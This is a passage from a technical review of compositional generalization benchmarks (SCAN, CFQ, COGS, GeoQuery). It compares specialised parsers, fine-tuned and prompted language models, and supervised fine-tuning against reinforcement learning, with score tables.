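Patel and colleagues also held out ten two-step manipulation tasks whose individual steps appeared in training. The demonstration improved success on these by up to 20.8% over a language instruction. The policy did about as well as a fine-tuned π0.5, a pretrained robot model, though Patel and colleagues caution that the two are not directly comparable. They found that the number of different training tasks mattered more than the number of demonstrations per task. When they trained the policy on only three ways of folding laundry, it often chose the wrong fold.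 It succeeded in 60% of attempts to fold from the bottom up, while a version given a language instruction succeeded every time.

A language model that acts directly as the robot's policy may benefit less from a demonstration. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites other 2026 work in which a single demonstration gave such models no overall gain. It suggests that which part of a demonstration to show, and when, also matters over the tens to hundreds of decisions in an episode.

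## Specialised architectures against fine-tuned language models on SCAN and CFQ

SCAN and CFQ allow a more direct comparison with pretrained models than robot demonstrations do, because many research groups have reported scores on the same splits. Both datasets test semantic parsing, which means translating a sentence into a formal representation such as a list of actions or a database query. By 2020 several specialised architectures were close to perfect on SCAN's "add jump" split, but most of them relied on assumptions that suited SCAN. Nobody had tried them on CFQ's MCD splits or fine-tuned a pretrained language model on either dataset until Furrer and colleagues did both. Their paper is the closest to a direct comparison from that period.

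### The systems

Furrer and colleagues compared designs made for SCAN with general networks, including an LSTM with attention, a transformer and the Evolved Transformer, a variant that an automated search found while optimising for English–German translation. Most of the SCAN designs start from the observation that a network can learn which action a word stands for separately from how a command arranges its actions.

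- CGPS (2019) gives every word two vectors, one that depends only on the word and one that also depends on the words around it. The context-dependent vectors determine which word the network attends to at each step, and the context-free vector of that word supplies the action. For "jump twice", the network should attend to "jump" two times and write JUMP each time.
- LANE (2020) has two cooperating parts. A Composer finds a pattern in the command, such as "x twice". A Solver translates the pattern into "X X" and fills in the value of x from a memory.
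- Synth (2020) trains on many small problems, as Lake's meta sequence-to-sequence network does. Its output is a set of explicit rules that accounts for the worked examples.
- NSEN (neural shuffle-exchange network, 2019) comes from research on networks that learn algorithms such as binary addition. Since fixed rules generate both SCAN and CFQ, it seemed possible that such a network could learn them as algorithms.

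The pretrained model was T5, which Google had trained to fill in missing stretches of English web text. Furrer and colleagues fine-tuned five sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion weights. As a control, they also trained the smallest, T5-small, from random weights, so that it differed from the pretrained version only in its starting point.

Some details of the set-up affect how to read the scores. T5's standard fine-tuning schedule caused overfitting on a dataset as small as SCAN, so Furrer and colleagues chose a shorter one based on results from a random split, not the test combinations. They ran most experiments five times, but ran the largest models on the older SCAN splits only once. T5's vocabulary has no curly braces, which every CFQ query needs, so they accepted an unknown-symbol marker in place of each brace.

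### The scores

Scores are percentages of exactly correct outputs, and a dash means no score was available. The scores for LANE, Synth and meta sequence-to-sequence learning, and for CGPS on the first three splits, come from earlier papers.

| System | Add jump | Around right | SCAN length | SCAN MCD | CFQ MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 6.1 | 14.9 |
| Transformer | 1.0 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 17.8 |
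| CGPS | 98.8 | 83.2 | 20.3 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| Meta sequence-to-sequence | 99.9 | 99.9 | 16.6 | – | – |
| LANE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| Synth | 100 | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| NSEN | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| T5-small, no pretraining | 1.4 | 5.3 | 19.4 | 0.9 | 21.4 |
| T5-small | 84.1 | 31.8 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 28.0 |
| T5-base | 99.5 | 33.2 | 14.4 | 15.4 | 31.2 |
| T5-11B | 98.3 | 49.2 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 40.9 |
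| T5-11B, simplified output | – | – | – | – | 42.1 |

Pretraining raised T5-small's accuracy on "add jump" from 1.4% to 84.1%, and T5-base reached 99.5%, about as good as the architectures designed for this split. Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining places similar words close together in the network's vectors, so that a network that can handle "run twice" can also handle "jump twice". This agrees with Lake and Baroni's finding that their LSTM's vector for "jump" was not close to that of any other verb. It would also explain why pretraining helped less with "around right", where the network has to work out a phrase rather than swap one word for another.

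Pretraining lowered T5-small's accuracy on SCAN's length split from 19.4% to 10.9%. T5-11B scored 2.0%, whereas LANE and Synth both scored 100%. Furrer and colleagues also broke down two of the MCD splits by sentence length. On both, pretraining improved accuracy only on sentences no longer than the longest in training. On longer sentences, accuracy was zero with or without pretraining.

CFQ is the harder test, and pretraining helped only modestly there. It raised T5-small's average accuracy across CFQ's three MCD splits from 21.4% to 28.0%. Accuracy then rose with model size, reaching 40.9% for T5-11B. Only T5-small was also tested without pretraining, so the results don't separate the effect of pretraining from that of size in the larger models. T5-11B's accuracy also varied widely between splits, from 61% on the first to about 30% on each of the other two.

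CGPS did worse on CFQ than every general network in the study. It assumes that each output symbol corresponds to some input word. This holds for SCAN but not for CFQ's database queries, which contain fixed keywords. Furrer and colleagues added extra symbols to the front of each question for the keywords to attach to and retuned the model's settings, but it still scored 7.1%. It lagged even further behind the general networks on easier splits with moderate compound divergence, so the difficulty of the MCD splits cannot fully explain its poor results. *Hierarchical Poset Decoding for Compositional Generalization in Language* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports scores between 1% and 5% on the three MCD splits from a separate test of CGPS.

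NSEN's 2.8% accuracy on new combinations is weak evidence about composition in particular, because the model never properly learned the task. Its best accuracy on a random split of CFQ was only 56.6%.

### A simpler way to write the answer

Furrer and colleagues got their best CFQ score by changing the form of the output. Consider the question "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?", where M0 to M3 stand for names. The question contains the verb once, but the query needs four separate clauses. They rewrote it in two steps:

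1. The original clauses are `M0 directed M2 . M1 directed M2 . M0 directed M3 . M1 directed M3`.
2. Grouping by subject gives `M0 { directed M2 . directed M3 } M1 { directed M2 . directed M3 }`.
3. Grouping the objects as well gives `M0 { directed { M2, M3 } } M1 { directed { M2, M3 } }`.

The model learns to write the last form, and a short program expands it into the full query. This intermediate representation follows the structure of the question more closely than the query does, and it makes the model less likely to leave out a clause, the most common mistake on CFQ.

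For T5-11B, the gain from 40.9% to 42.1% is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Smaller networks gained much more. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a similar simplification raised average accuracy on the MCD splits from 18% to 31% for an ordinary transformer and from 15% to 26% for an LSTM. The transformer, without any pretraining, therefore did as well on the simpler queries as the pretrained T5-base did on the original ones. This suggests that at least some of CFQ's difficulty comes from the notation of its queries.

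### Designs missing from the comparison

Two specialised designs, CGPS and NSEN, scored lower on CFQ than both pretrained and unpretrained general networks. Furrer and colleagues conclude that, for the designs they tested, gains on one benchmark did not carry over to another. Their evidence supports this conclusion, but not the broader one that people often draw from it about specialised architectures in general.

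LANE and Synth, the designs with perfect SCAN scores, were never tested on CFQ. Furrer and colleagues expected both to need substantial changes to run on it, and left open whether either would do better than CGPS. For meta sequence-to-sequence learning, they report only Lake's own SCAN scores, and testing it on CFQ would have required designing new training problems.

Neural module networks were absent for a different reason. Producing a layout from a question is itself semantic parsing, so Furrer and colleagues say that module networks are "not an alternative" for this task. Their remark concerns which part of the system does the parsing, not how well modules recombine once a layout exists. The comparison also didn't include compositional plan vectors, which represent behaviour rather than sentences.

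A ranking of these systems also partly reflects differences in the help each one had. T5 was pretrained on a very large amount of English text. Meta sequence-to-sequence learning and Synth were trained on task-specific problems, and another SCAN design needed a list of interchangeable words. CGPS had none of this help.

### Parsers that overtook T5 on CFQ

T5's lead on CFQ lasted only a few months. Guo and colleagues started from the fact that the clauses of a CFQ query have no natural order. "Who influences Maxim Gorky and marries Siri von Essen?" has the same answer whichever condition comes first. A sequence-to-sequence model still has to write the clauses in some order, which is alphabetical in CFQ, so it can learn accidental patterns in which clause tends to follow which. If "influences" and "marries" never occurred together in training, it may fail to write the second after the first.

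Their method, hierarchical poset decoding, treats the query as a partially ordered set (a poset), in which some elements come before others and some have no order between them. It works in three stages:

1. A network predicts a sketch of the query, a graph in which every relation appears only as P and every name as E. Branches that have no order between them grow independently from the same context.
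2. A table of phrases and their likely translations, which a statistical tool extracted from the training data, lists the relations and names that the question might mention.
3. The system fills the sketch's paths with these candidates in every possible way. A classifier judges whether each filled path follows from the question, and the accepted paths together make up the query.

It scored 79.6%, 59.6% and 67.8% on the three splits, an average of 69.0%. The average dropped to 56.7% when an ordinary sequence-to-sequence model predicted the sketch instead, and to about 13% without the separation into sketch and details, so this separation contributed more than the treatment of order.

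Liu, An and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Algebraic Recombination for Compositional Generalization*, went further with LeAR, which builds a tree over the question and computes the meaning from the bottom up. The design follows an old principle from the study of meaning, that the meaning of a whole is a function of the meanings of its parts:

m(f(e₁, …, eₖ)) = g(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ)).

Here f is a rule of grammar that joins expressions e₁ to eₖ, m gives the meaning of an expression, and g is the operation on meanings that goes with f. Plan vectors use only addition as g, whereas LeAR has several operations and learns which to use. For "Who directed and edited M0?", it would proceed roughly like this:

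1. A network called the Composer scores each pair of neighbouring words or phrases and merges the highest-scoring pair. It repeats this until the whole question is one tree, in which "directed and edited" should be a branch.
2. When a branch forms a complete phrase, the Composer replaces its vector with one of a few category symbols. The rest of the tree then depends only on the category, so "directed and edited" can go wherever "directed" can.
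3. A second network, the Interpreter, assigns a meaning to each basic phrase: a relation for "directed", another for "edited", and an entity for M0.
4. The Interpreter chooses an operation for each larger branch. Conjunction combines the two relations, and an operation called JOIN applies the result to M0, which gives the people who did both.

The training data doesn't include the correct trees. LeAR samples trees and operations, runs them, and receives a reward for the overlap between its query and the correct one. The layout predictors of module networks were trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning, which is similarly hard to start from scratch, so Liu and colleagues trained on short questions first. Without this step, average accuracy on CFQ fell from 90.9% to 71.9% and varied widely between runs.

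LeAR's 90.9% was more than twice T5-11B's score. Its accuracy declined slowly with question length and was still 86.3% on the longest questions. On COGS, LeAR scored 97.7%. Solving only the lexical cases would give about 86%, so it must have solved most of the structural cases too. LeAR did not use a pretrained language model. Liu and colleagues report that one GPU is enough to reproduce the work, and that one CPU is enough for COGS.

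The tree seems to be the crucial part. When Liu and colleagues replaced the network that builds it with one that represents each stretch of text by its two ends, accuracy on CFQ dropped to 30.4%, below that of T5-base. Removing the category symbols lowered accuracy by only about 5 points.

But LeAR's designers also gave it information that T5 lacked by specifying its operations by hand for each dataset, and they would have to do so again for any new one. The method also assumes that each element of the meaning corresponds to some part of the sentence. Liu and colleagues give "Obama's brother" as a counterexample, if the formal language expresses it as a sibling who is male, because neither "sibling" nor "male" has its own word. On CFQ, the hand-written operations and the learned tree together beat general pretraining by a wide margin. It is hard to say whether this result came from the architecture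 or from the designers' knowledge of CFQ, and the same problem arose for module networks with expert layouts.

Another option is to build the recombinations into the training data and leave the network unchanged. GECA, which Furrer and colleagues include in their review, finds templates that recur in the training data and fills them with other fragments seen in similar contexts. It reached 87% on "add jump" and 82% on "around right". Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Substitute Components for Compositional Generalization*, swap whole phrases between examples, and a learned component favours swaps that are difficult for the network. Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025), in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, rewrite SCAN commands with templates mined from the training set, without adding examples. Their small transformer reached 47.8% on "add jump" and about 20% on "around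 right". These scores are far below those of the best SCAN designs, but Katrapati and Shrivastava object that such designs have not been shown to scale beyond the benchmarks.

### Questions written by people

Programs generated the sentences in CFQ, COGS and SCAN. People phrase the same request in many ways, so a method that relies on a regular correspondence between words and meanings may fail on sentences they write. In *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020) tested this on GeoQuery, several hundred questions about US geography that people wrote. Besides the standard split, they used three that hold out combinations. The first puts the longest queries in the test set. The second, the template split, tests on query patterns that never occur in training. The third applies the MCD idea to the queries alone, because no known rules generated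 the questions.

| System | Standard | Template | Length | MCD (queries only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGPS | 62.1% | 32.8% | 9.3% | 32.3% |
| T5-base | 92.9% | 87.0% | 39.1% | 54.3% |
| NQG | 76.8% | 61.9% | 37.4% | 41.1% |
| NQG with T5-base | 92.9% | 88.8% | 52.2% | 56.6% |

CGPS beat T5-base on SCAN's length split, 20.3% to 14.4%, but did far worse on GeoQuery's length split, probably in large part because it had to learn English from about 440 examples. Shaw and colleagues did not test meta sequence-to-sequence learning because it depends on word groups that are hard to supply for questions written by people.

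NQG, the system that Shaw and colleagues designed, learns a grammar. At first the grammar has one rule for every training example, so that it does nothing but memorise. The program then looks for a more general rule that makes some of the existing ones unnecessary. On SCAN, for example, "x thrice" → "x x x" replaces a separate rule for every phrase that ends in "thrice". The search stops when no new rule reduces

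L = l_N·C_N + l_T·C_T − Σ log₂(|Z(x, y)| / |Z(x, ∗)|).

C_N and C_T count the placeholders and the ordinary symbols in all the rules, and l_N and l_T are the weights on those counts. Z(x, y) is the set of derivations that turn the input x into the correct output y, and Z(x, ∗) is the set that turn x into any output. The first two terms favour a short grammar, and the last favours one in which a large share of the derivations from x produce y. BERT, a pretrained language model, then helps choose among the possible derivations for a new question.

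The grammar got 100% on every SCAN split in the study, including length and MCD. On GeoQuery it often gave no answer. On the MCD-style split it answered 44% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were right. Shaw and colleagues therefore used the grammar where it gave an answer and T5 everywhere else. The combination beat T5-base by 13 points on the length split and by about 2 on the MCD-style split, and did no worse on the standard split.

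On Spider, a dataset of questions paired with SQL database queries, the hybrid scored the same as T5 alone. The grammar answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly, because parts of an SQL query that belong together are often far apart. The hybrid therefore does little worse than T5 where the grammar fails, but its benefit depends on a fairly close match between the structure of the question and that of the query.

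These results are consistent with Furrer and colleagues' view that a ranking on one benchmark is a poor guide to the ranking on another. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) tested this more broadly, comparing six approaches on eighteen compositional splits from four datasets. The rankings differed between datasets. Two splits were more likely to produce similar rankings if their examples came from the same source than if they defined compositionality in the same way. This makes it hard to identify the best approach overall from SCAN or CFQ results.

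### Whether larger models close the gap

T5's steady improvement with size on CFQ suggested that a large enough model might solve the problem without special design. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, using T5 with up to 11 billion weights and Google's PaLM with up to 540 billion. They fine-tuned the models with up to 62 billion weights. Their datasets were CFQ, COGS, GeoQuery and SMCalFlow-CS. In SMCalFlow-CS, a request may need two skills that are rarely combined in training, such as creating a calendar event and looking up someone's manager.

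On every dataset except CFQ, accuracy on new combinations stayed flat or fell as the fine-tuned models grew. Mislabelled or ambiguous examples explained only 10–15% of the errors that Qiu and colleagues inspected on the compositional splits, so the models still had room to improve. Small differences are unreliable because the test sets were small samples and each experiment was run once, but the overall pattern holds across several datasets.

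In one example, T5-small was asked to schedule a Tuesday morning meeting "with my team" and correctly looked up the team's members. Given the same request, T5-11B created an event titled "Team Meeting" and invited nobody, because it used only the calendar skill. For "what river flows through m0", T5-11B wrote the symbol for "located in" instead of "flows through". In the training queries, "located in" followed "river" 51 times and "flows through" only 4 times. On that split, 72% of the model's errors replaced a rarer sequence of three symbols with a more common one. Larger models made fewer syntax errors, but fine-tuning also made them fit the patterns in the training set more closely.

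If so, changing fewer weights should help. Prompt tuning keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains only a small set of new ones. Its accuracy improved more with model size than that of full fine-tuning, and was sometimes higher at the same size. Prompting with examples, without any training, also improved with size, but on most splits it remained below much smaller fine-tuned models. Qiu and colleagues also found that simpler output formats improved accuracy at every size without changing the effect of size. More than 60% of the CFQ errors after fine-tuning or prompt tuning were missing clauses, and the grouped format prevented most of them.

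### Words the model has already met

The "add jump" split tests composition only if the network has never been trained on "jump" in a longer phrase. This holds for a network that starts from random weights, but T5 was pretrained on about a trillion tokens of web text, which must contain "jump" in many constructions. The same problem affects COGS, where "hedgehog" is supposed to be new in the object position. Psychologists who test children's grammar use invented words for this reason. The 2020 comparison had no such control, so T5's 99.5% on "add jump" is weaker evidence of composition than the same score from a network trained only on SCAN.

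COGS can be used to test whether T5 benefits from having seen the held-out words in pretraining, because a program can replace them with new ones. Fine-tuned T5-base gets 83% of the new combinations right with the original words, but 64–69% with invented strings such as "bahufowu" that do not occur in its pretraining text. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* extended this experiment and also found that pretrained models lost a great deal of accuracy when the words changed, while models without pretraining did not.

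However, most of the loss with invented strings seems to come from the model's trouble with strange words rather than from a failure to combine parts. On the lexical cases alone, T5-base scores 74–80%, down from 96%. It does no better, at 70–78%, on sentences that keep the invented word in the position where it appeared in training, so moving the word to a new position seems to add little difficulty.

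T5-base does worse under a harsher replacement, in which each held-out word becomes a new vocabulary entry with a random starting vector. Its accuracy falls to 32%, and two other ways of choosing the starting vector bring it down to 6%. Here the position does matter. The 32% version gets 79% right when the new word stays in its familiar position, but only 37% of the lexical cases. In the same test, a T5-small without pretraining gets 75% of the new combinations right, while the fully pretrained one gets 28%. So pretraining can make a network worse at using a word from outside its vocabulary. Such words are unusual in practice, since a new name is normally split into familiar fragments. They are still a good test of Fodor and Pylyshyn's idea, because a symbol's starting vector should make no difference to a system that works on symbols.

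The worry also applies to image models. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues studied CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with captions. In a synthetic test, accuracy fell steadily as training included fewer of the tested combinations.

However, prior exposure cannot explain all the benefits of pretraining. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) pretrained models only on languages other than English, or only on program code, and both improved accuracy on the English commands of SCAN and the English sentences of COGS. These models are unlikely to have seen "hedgehog" used as an object. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly reduced accuracy, so the pretraining data has to resemble language to some degree. Orhan also found that larger models are harder to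 train from scratch on these small datasets, which suggests that pretraining helps partly by making large networks trainable.

The objection applies less to CFQ's MCD splits, which hold out combinations of rules rather than particular words, so T5-small's 6.6-point gain there probably does not come from vocabulary. In any case, controlling for exposure would only lower the pretrained models' scores, so LeAR would still lead.

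The structural cases of COGS support the same conclusion. T5's pretraining data must have included a vast number of sentences like "The cake on the table burned". *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* reports that fine-tuned T5 got 0% on such sentences, 0% on deeper nesting of clauses and 9% on deeper nesting of phrases, against 97% on the lexical cases. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, argue that such gaps between COGS tasks reflect deep properties of the tasks themselves. In T5's case, at least, pretraining on the English construction was not enough, because the model still had to learn from fine-tuning how to write the corresponding formula, and none of the fine-tuning examples showed one.

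## Prompted and reinforcement-trained language models on the same tests

Language models given the plain prompts that Qiu and colleagues tried mostly did worse than much smaller fine-tuned models, but two other papers from 2022 showed that the form of the prompt matters a great deal. Both used code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained further on code. OpenAI has long since replaced that model, so the scores are out of date, but they still help explain where the ability to recombine parts came from.

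### Splitting a SCAN command

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had the model split a hard problem into easier ones and solve them in order. For SCAN they wrote two prompts. The first contains 8 worked examples of splitting a command into shorter commands, and the second contains 14 worked examples of translating a command into actions. The system handles "look around right thrice and walk twice" as follows:

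1. The model receives the splitting prompt and the command, and lists four shorter commands: "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice".
2. The model receives the 14 translation examples followed by "look right", and answers `"TURN_RIGHT" + "LOOK"`.
3. A program adds this question and answer to the prompt and asks for "look around right". The model only has to repeat its earlier answer four times, which it writes as `("TURN_RIGHT" + "LOOK") * 4`.
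4. The next answer adds `* 3` for "thrice", and the one after that is `"WALK" * 2`.
5. The last question is the original command. All its pieces are now in the prompt, and the model joins them.
6. A script expands the result into 26 actions.

The command translates to 26 actions, so it belongs to the test set of SCAN's length split. The table gives accuracy on that split. Chain-of-thought prompting uses the same 14 translation examples, with their intermediate steps, but does not break the command into parts first. Ordinary prompting uses the examples without the steps.

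| Prompting method | code-davinci-002 | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 (100 commands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.7% | 0.4% | 6.0% |
| Chain-of-thought | 16.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Least-to-most | 99.7% | 60.7% | 76.0% |

All three methods used the compact Python notation, and the chain-of-thought prompt also had the 14 translation examples but got 16.2%, so neither the notation nor the examples alone explain the gain. The difference comes from splitting the command and feeding earlier answers into later questions. Zhou and colleagues got the same accuracy on SCAN's other splits, as expected, since the method does no training and a split only decides which commands to test.

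The best model made 13 mistakes on the length split. In six, it misinterpreted "twice" or "thrice" after "around", for example repeating a turn and a run 9 times instead of 12 (4 × 3). In the other seven, it treated "after" as "and", so it got both halves right but put them in the wrong order.

### Parsing CFQ questions with prompts

Unlike SCAN commands, CFQ questions cannot be translated one phrase at a time, because the translation of a phrase depends on the rest of the question. "Art director" becomes `?x0 art_directed M0` in a question about the art director of M0, but `?x1 a art_director` in a question about any art director. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) also note in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* that CFQ queries use more than 50 Freebase types and relations, whose names a model cannot predict without examples.

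Their method, dynamic least-to-most prompting, starts by having the model parse the question. Take a question that asks for a film editor with two influences, one a cinematographer who wrote M3, M4 and M5, and the other the editor of M1:

1. One prompt has the model mark the noun phrases. Placeholders replace them (N1 for "film editor", N2 for "a cinematographer" and so on), which leaves "Which N1 was influenced by N2 that wrote N3 and influenced by N4".
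2. A second prompt has the model find the subclause "N2 that wrote N3". This becomes N5, leaving "Which N1 was influenced by N5 and influenced by N4".
3. Further prompts have the model mark the verb phrases, label the parts of speech and reduce each verb to its basic form. A few lines of Python assemble the results into a tree.
4. A matching program chooses between 4 and 35 worked examples from a pool of 1,000. It looks first for examples whose trees have a similar shape, and then for examples that contain the same phrases.
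5. The program turns the tree into a series of questions, from simple to complex, and the model translates them in order. Each is a complete question, such as "What was directed by M3", so the model has the context it needs.

Drozdov and colleagues drew the pool at random from the training set, taking about 1% of the 95,743 questions in each MCD split. They compared their results with published scores for fine-tuned models and specialised parsers, all of which used the whole training set.

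| System | MCD1 | MCD2 | MCD3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 3 billion weights | 65.0% | 41.0% | 42.6% | 49.5% |
| Hierarchical poset decoding | 79.6% | 59.6% | 67.8% | 69.0% |
| T5, 3 billion weights, simplified output | 88.4% | 85.3% | 77.9% | 83.9% |
| LeAR | 91.7% | 89.2% | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| Dynamic least-to-most prompting | 94.3% | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.0% |

The prompted model made about 45% fewer errors than LeAR, the best earlier parser. On COGS it scored 99.2%, compared with 97.7% for LeAR. A T5-base model scored 99.5% after training with additional examples that a learned grammar had recombined.

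Drozdov and colleagues also made the CFQ task somewhat easier by replacing Freebase's identifiers with readable names, 52 of which they mapped by hand in about an hour, and removing some redundant clauses. When they fine-tuned T5-base on the same simplified data, its scores stayed within one or two points of the published ones, so the simplification probably does not explain their lead over T5.

### Who supplies the decomposition

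In the SCAN experiment, the people who wrote the prompt supplied the decomposition. Zhou and colleagues say that the 14 translation examples are "intended to fully cover the semantics of the SCAN commands". The 8 splitting examples show which words apply to which phrases, for instance that "thrice" applies to the whole of "look around right". This is much like giving a module network expert layouts, except that the designer puts the structure in the prompt instead of the network's wiring. The model still contributes a lot, because it applies the pattern to thousands of new commands without further training. But the 99.7% score depends on both the pretrained model and the prompt writers' knowledge of SCAN's grammar. Without the splitting examples, the same model scored about 16%.

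*Route-and-Reason* (2025) continues the practice, with examples of splitting SCAN commands in almost the same format, which its designers used to collect training data. MIRAGE, a newer specialised model from *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), goes further. It trains on randomly generated grammars, then receives a specification of SCAN's grammar and scores 99.59%. The same paper also reports a test of a standard transformer that was trained on SCAN and had the list of rules in its input. The list lowered its accuracy on some splits and helped only slightly on the length split. So a description of the structure helps only a system that can already apply it, as code-davinci-002 evidently could.

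The CFQ method is arguably less hand-made, since the model does the parsing, a program chooses the examples, and the examples show which relation goes with which verb. Drozdov and colleagues call the method generic and note that it needed only minimal changes for COGS. Their comparison of prompts on 500 questions from MCD1 also supports this view, because the model got most of the questions right without decomposition. Ordinary prompting, with examples chosen by word overlap and a vote over 16 sampled answers, reached 80.8%, compared with 87.2% for chain-of-thought prompting and 94.4% for the full method. Decomposition therefore removed about 70% of the errors left by ordinary prompting.

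The reply is partly right. The CFQ prompts do not contain the rules for translating questions into queries, whereas the SCAN prompts more or less do. But the CFQ prompts contain about thirty or more bracketed questions for each of the first three parsing steps, and COGS needed its own parsing prompts and matching rules. Drozdov and colleagues also picked the 89 examples in the COGS pool by hand, to cover each kind of verb and verb phrase. COGS includes sentences with up to twelve nested "that" clauses, a kind of nesting on which fine-tuned T5 had scored 0%. For these, they wrote a prompt that extracts the outermost clause and a program that applies it repeatedly until none is left, so the recursion comes from a loop they wrote.

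The method therefore seems to rely on hand design about as much as LeAR does, but for a different part of the task. LeAR's designers specified the operations on meanings, and LeAR learned to find the tree in training. Drozdov and colleagues specified how to find the tree, and the model inferred the meanings from examples. Writing prompts takes much less work than designing and training a parser, which is an advantage for pretrained models, but this doesn't show that pretraining alone provides the decomposition.

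In both papers, the model may already have seen the test data on the web. Drozdov and colleagues argue that memorisation would have helped ordinary prompting as well, and that the intermediate questions were new. The second argument is stronger, since ordinary prompting did quite well on CFQ.

### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, May 2026) compares two ways to improve compositional generalization through training instead of prompting. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the correct output token by token. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model writes complete answers and receives a reward based on the finished answer. Fu and Liu tested both methods on SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and CFQ, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, open models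 from 2024 with eight and seven billion weights.

Their reinforcement-learning method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each input, the model samples 8 answers. The simplest reward r is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Each answer then gets an advantage,

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of the eight answers are right, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so the right answers get about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, within limits that stop the model from changing too quickly. Reinforcement learning from scratch was unstable, so Fu and Liu began with a period of supervised fine-tuning.

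The table gives the average accuracy over three runs with the exact-match reward.

| Test | Llama, supervised | Llama, reinforcement | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, turn left | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| GeoQuery, template | 50.4% | 52.5% | 73.7% | 75.3% |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.2% | 45.9% | 28.2% | 32.1% |
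| CFQ, average of MCD splits | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

Reinforcement learning did better on every test, but mostly by 1 to 4 points. Fu and Liu also tried a composite reward, which gives partial credit for using the right primitives and for arranging them in the right pattern. It raised Llama's score to 23.4% on SCAN's length split and 83.9% on CFQ, but otherwise made little difference.

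These scores suggest that the tests are still hard for newer pretrained models. The models have clearly improved on CFQ, where Llama gets 81% with ordinary fine-tuning and the three-billion-weight T5 got 49.5%, but both are still well below the 90.9% that LeAR reached in 2021. On SCAN's length split, the newer models do about as well as the LSTM of 2017, and on "turn left" they do worse than the 90% that Lake and Baroni reported for theirs. Their COGS scores are slightly below the roughly 86% that a model would get by solving only the lexical cases.

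Fu and Liu found that the supervised models, when they made errors, used three-symbol sequences common in the training data more often than the reinforcement-trained models did. This matches the copying that Qiu and colleagues had seen in T5. Fu and Liu also gave each Llama model several attempts at each question. On SCAN's length split, the supervised model got 11.0% right in one attempt and 23.8% when any of ten attempts could count. The model trained with the composite reward got 23.9% in one attempt and 24.4% in ten. On the hardest CFQ split, the two were also nearly level after ten attempts, at 83.3% and 83.6%. So reinforcement learning made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already sometimes produce, and added hardly any new ones.

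On SCAN, the gains were largest for outputs of 24 to 26 actions, just beyond the training length, and accuracy fell for longer ones. With the composite reward, Llama's outputs matched the correct pattern of actions in 92% of positions on average, but only 23% of the outputs were entirely correct.

### Supervised traces as a supply of parts

In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (June 2026), Kong, Liu and colleagues proposed an explanation for why supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning works better than supervised fine-tuning alone. They describe a model's written step-by-step reasoning, or trace, as a combination of skills, such as substituting one expression into another, and routing, which determines which earlier result each step uses. They call both "modules", but these are patterns in what the model does and need not correspond to separate parts of the network,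 as they do in a neural module network.

Supervised traces contain all the modules, but each module nearly always appears in the same company, so the model has no way to tell which part of a trace did what. Reinforcement learning separates them because the model tries many variations and the reward favours those that work. Suppose that a particular step E appears in a share p of the model's attempts, and that attempts with the step succeed more often than attempts without it by a margin Δ. Bayes' rule then gives

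P(E | success) − p = p(1 − p)Δ / P(success).

If the model tries the step in 10% of its attempts (p = 10%), and attempts succeed 60% of the time with the step and 10% of the time without it, the overall success rate is 15% and the step appears in 40% of the successful attempts. Training on successes therefore makes the step much more common. But if p is zero, reinforcement learning cannot find the step, because the model never tries it. This fits Fu and Liu's result, since their supervised model could already produce most of the answers that reinforcement learning moved to first place.

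Kong and colleagues tested the account on artificial puzzles in which a model applies a chain of functions to a string of letters. The puzzles use 24 functions, which serve as skills, and 10 routing rules, which determine which earlier outputs a function receives. For example, f₇(f₁₁(x), f₃(x)) applies functions 11 and 3 to the same string and passes both results to function 7. The model trained only on chains of three functions. Supervised training used correct written solutions, while reinforcement learning based its reward only on the final string.

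- **Single functions.** The model had never practised a function on its own. Reinforcement learning nevertheless raised its accuracy on single functions by 43.7 points over supervised training alone. On unseen chains of other lengths, up to eight functions, the gain averaged about 40 points.
- **Practice on parts or on combinations.** Starting from the same supervised model, Kong and colleagues ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single functions or chains of three, then tested on unseen chains of four. Accuracy was 4.8% before, 14.8% after practice on single functions, and 42.6% after practice on chains.
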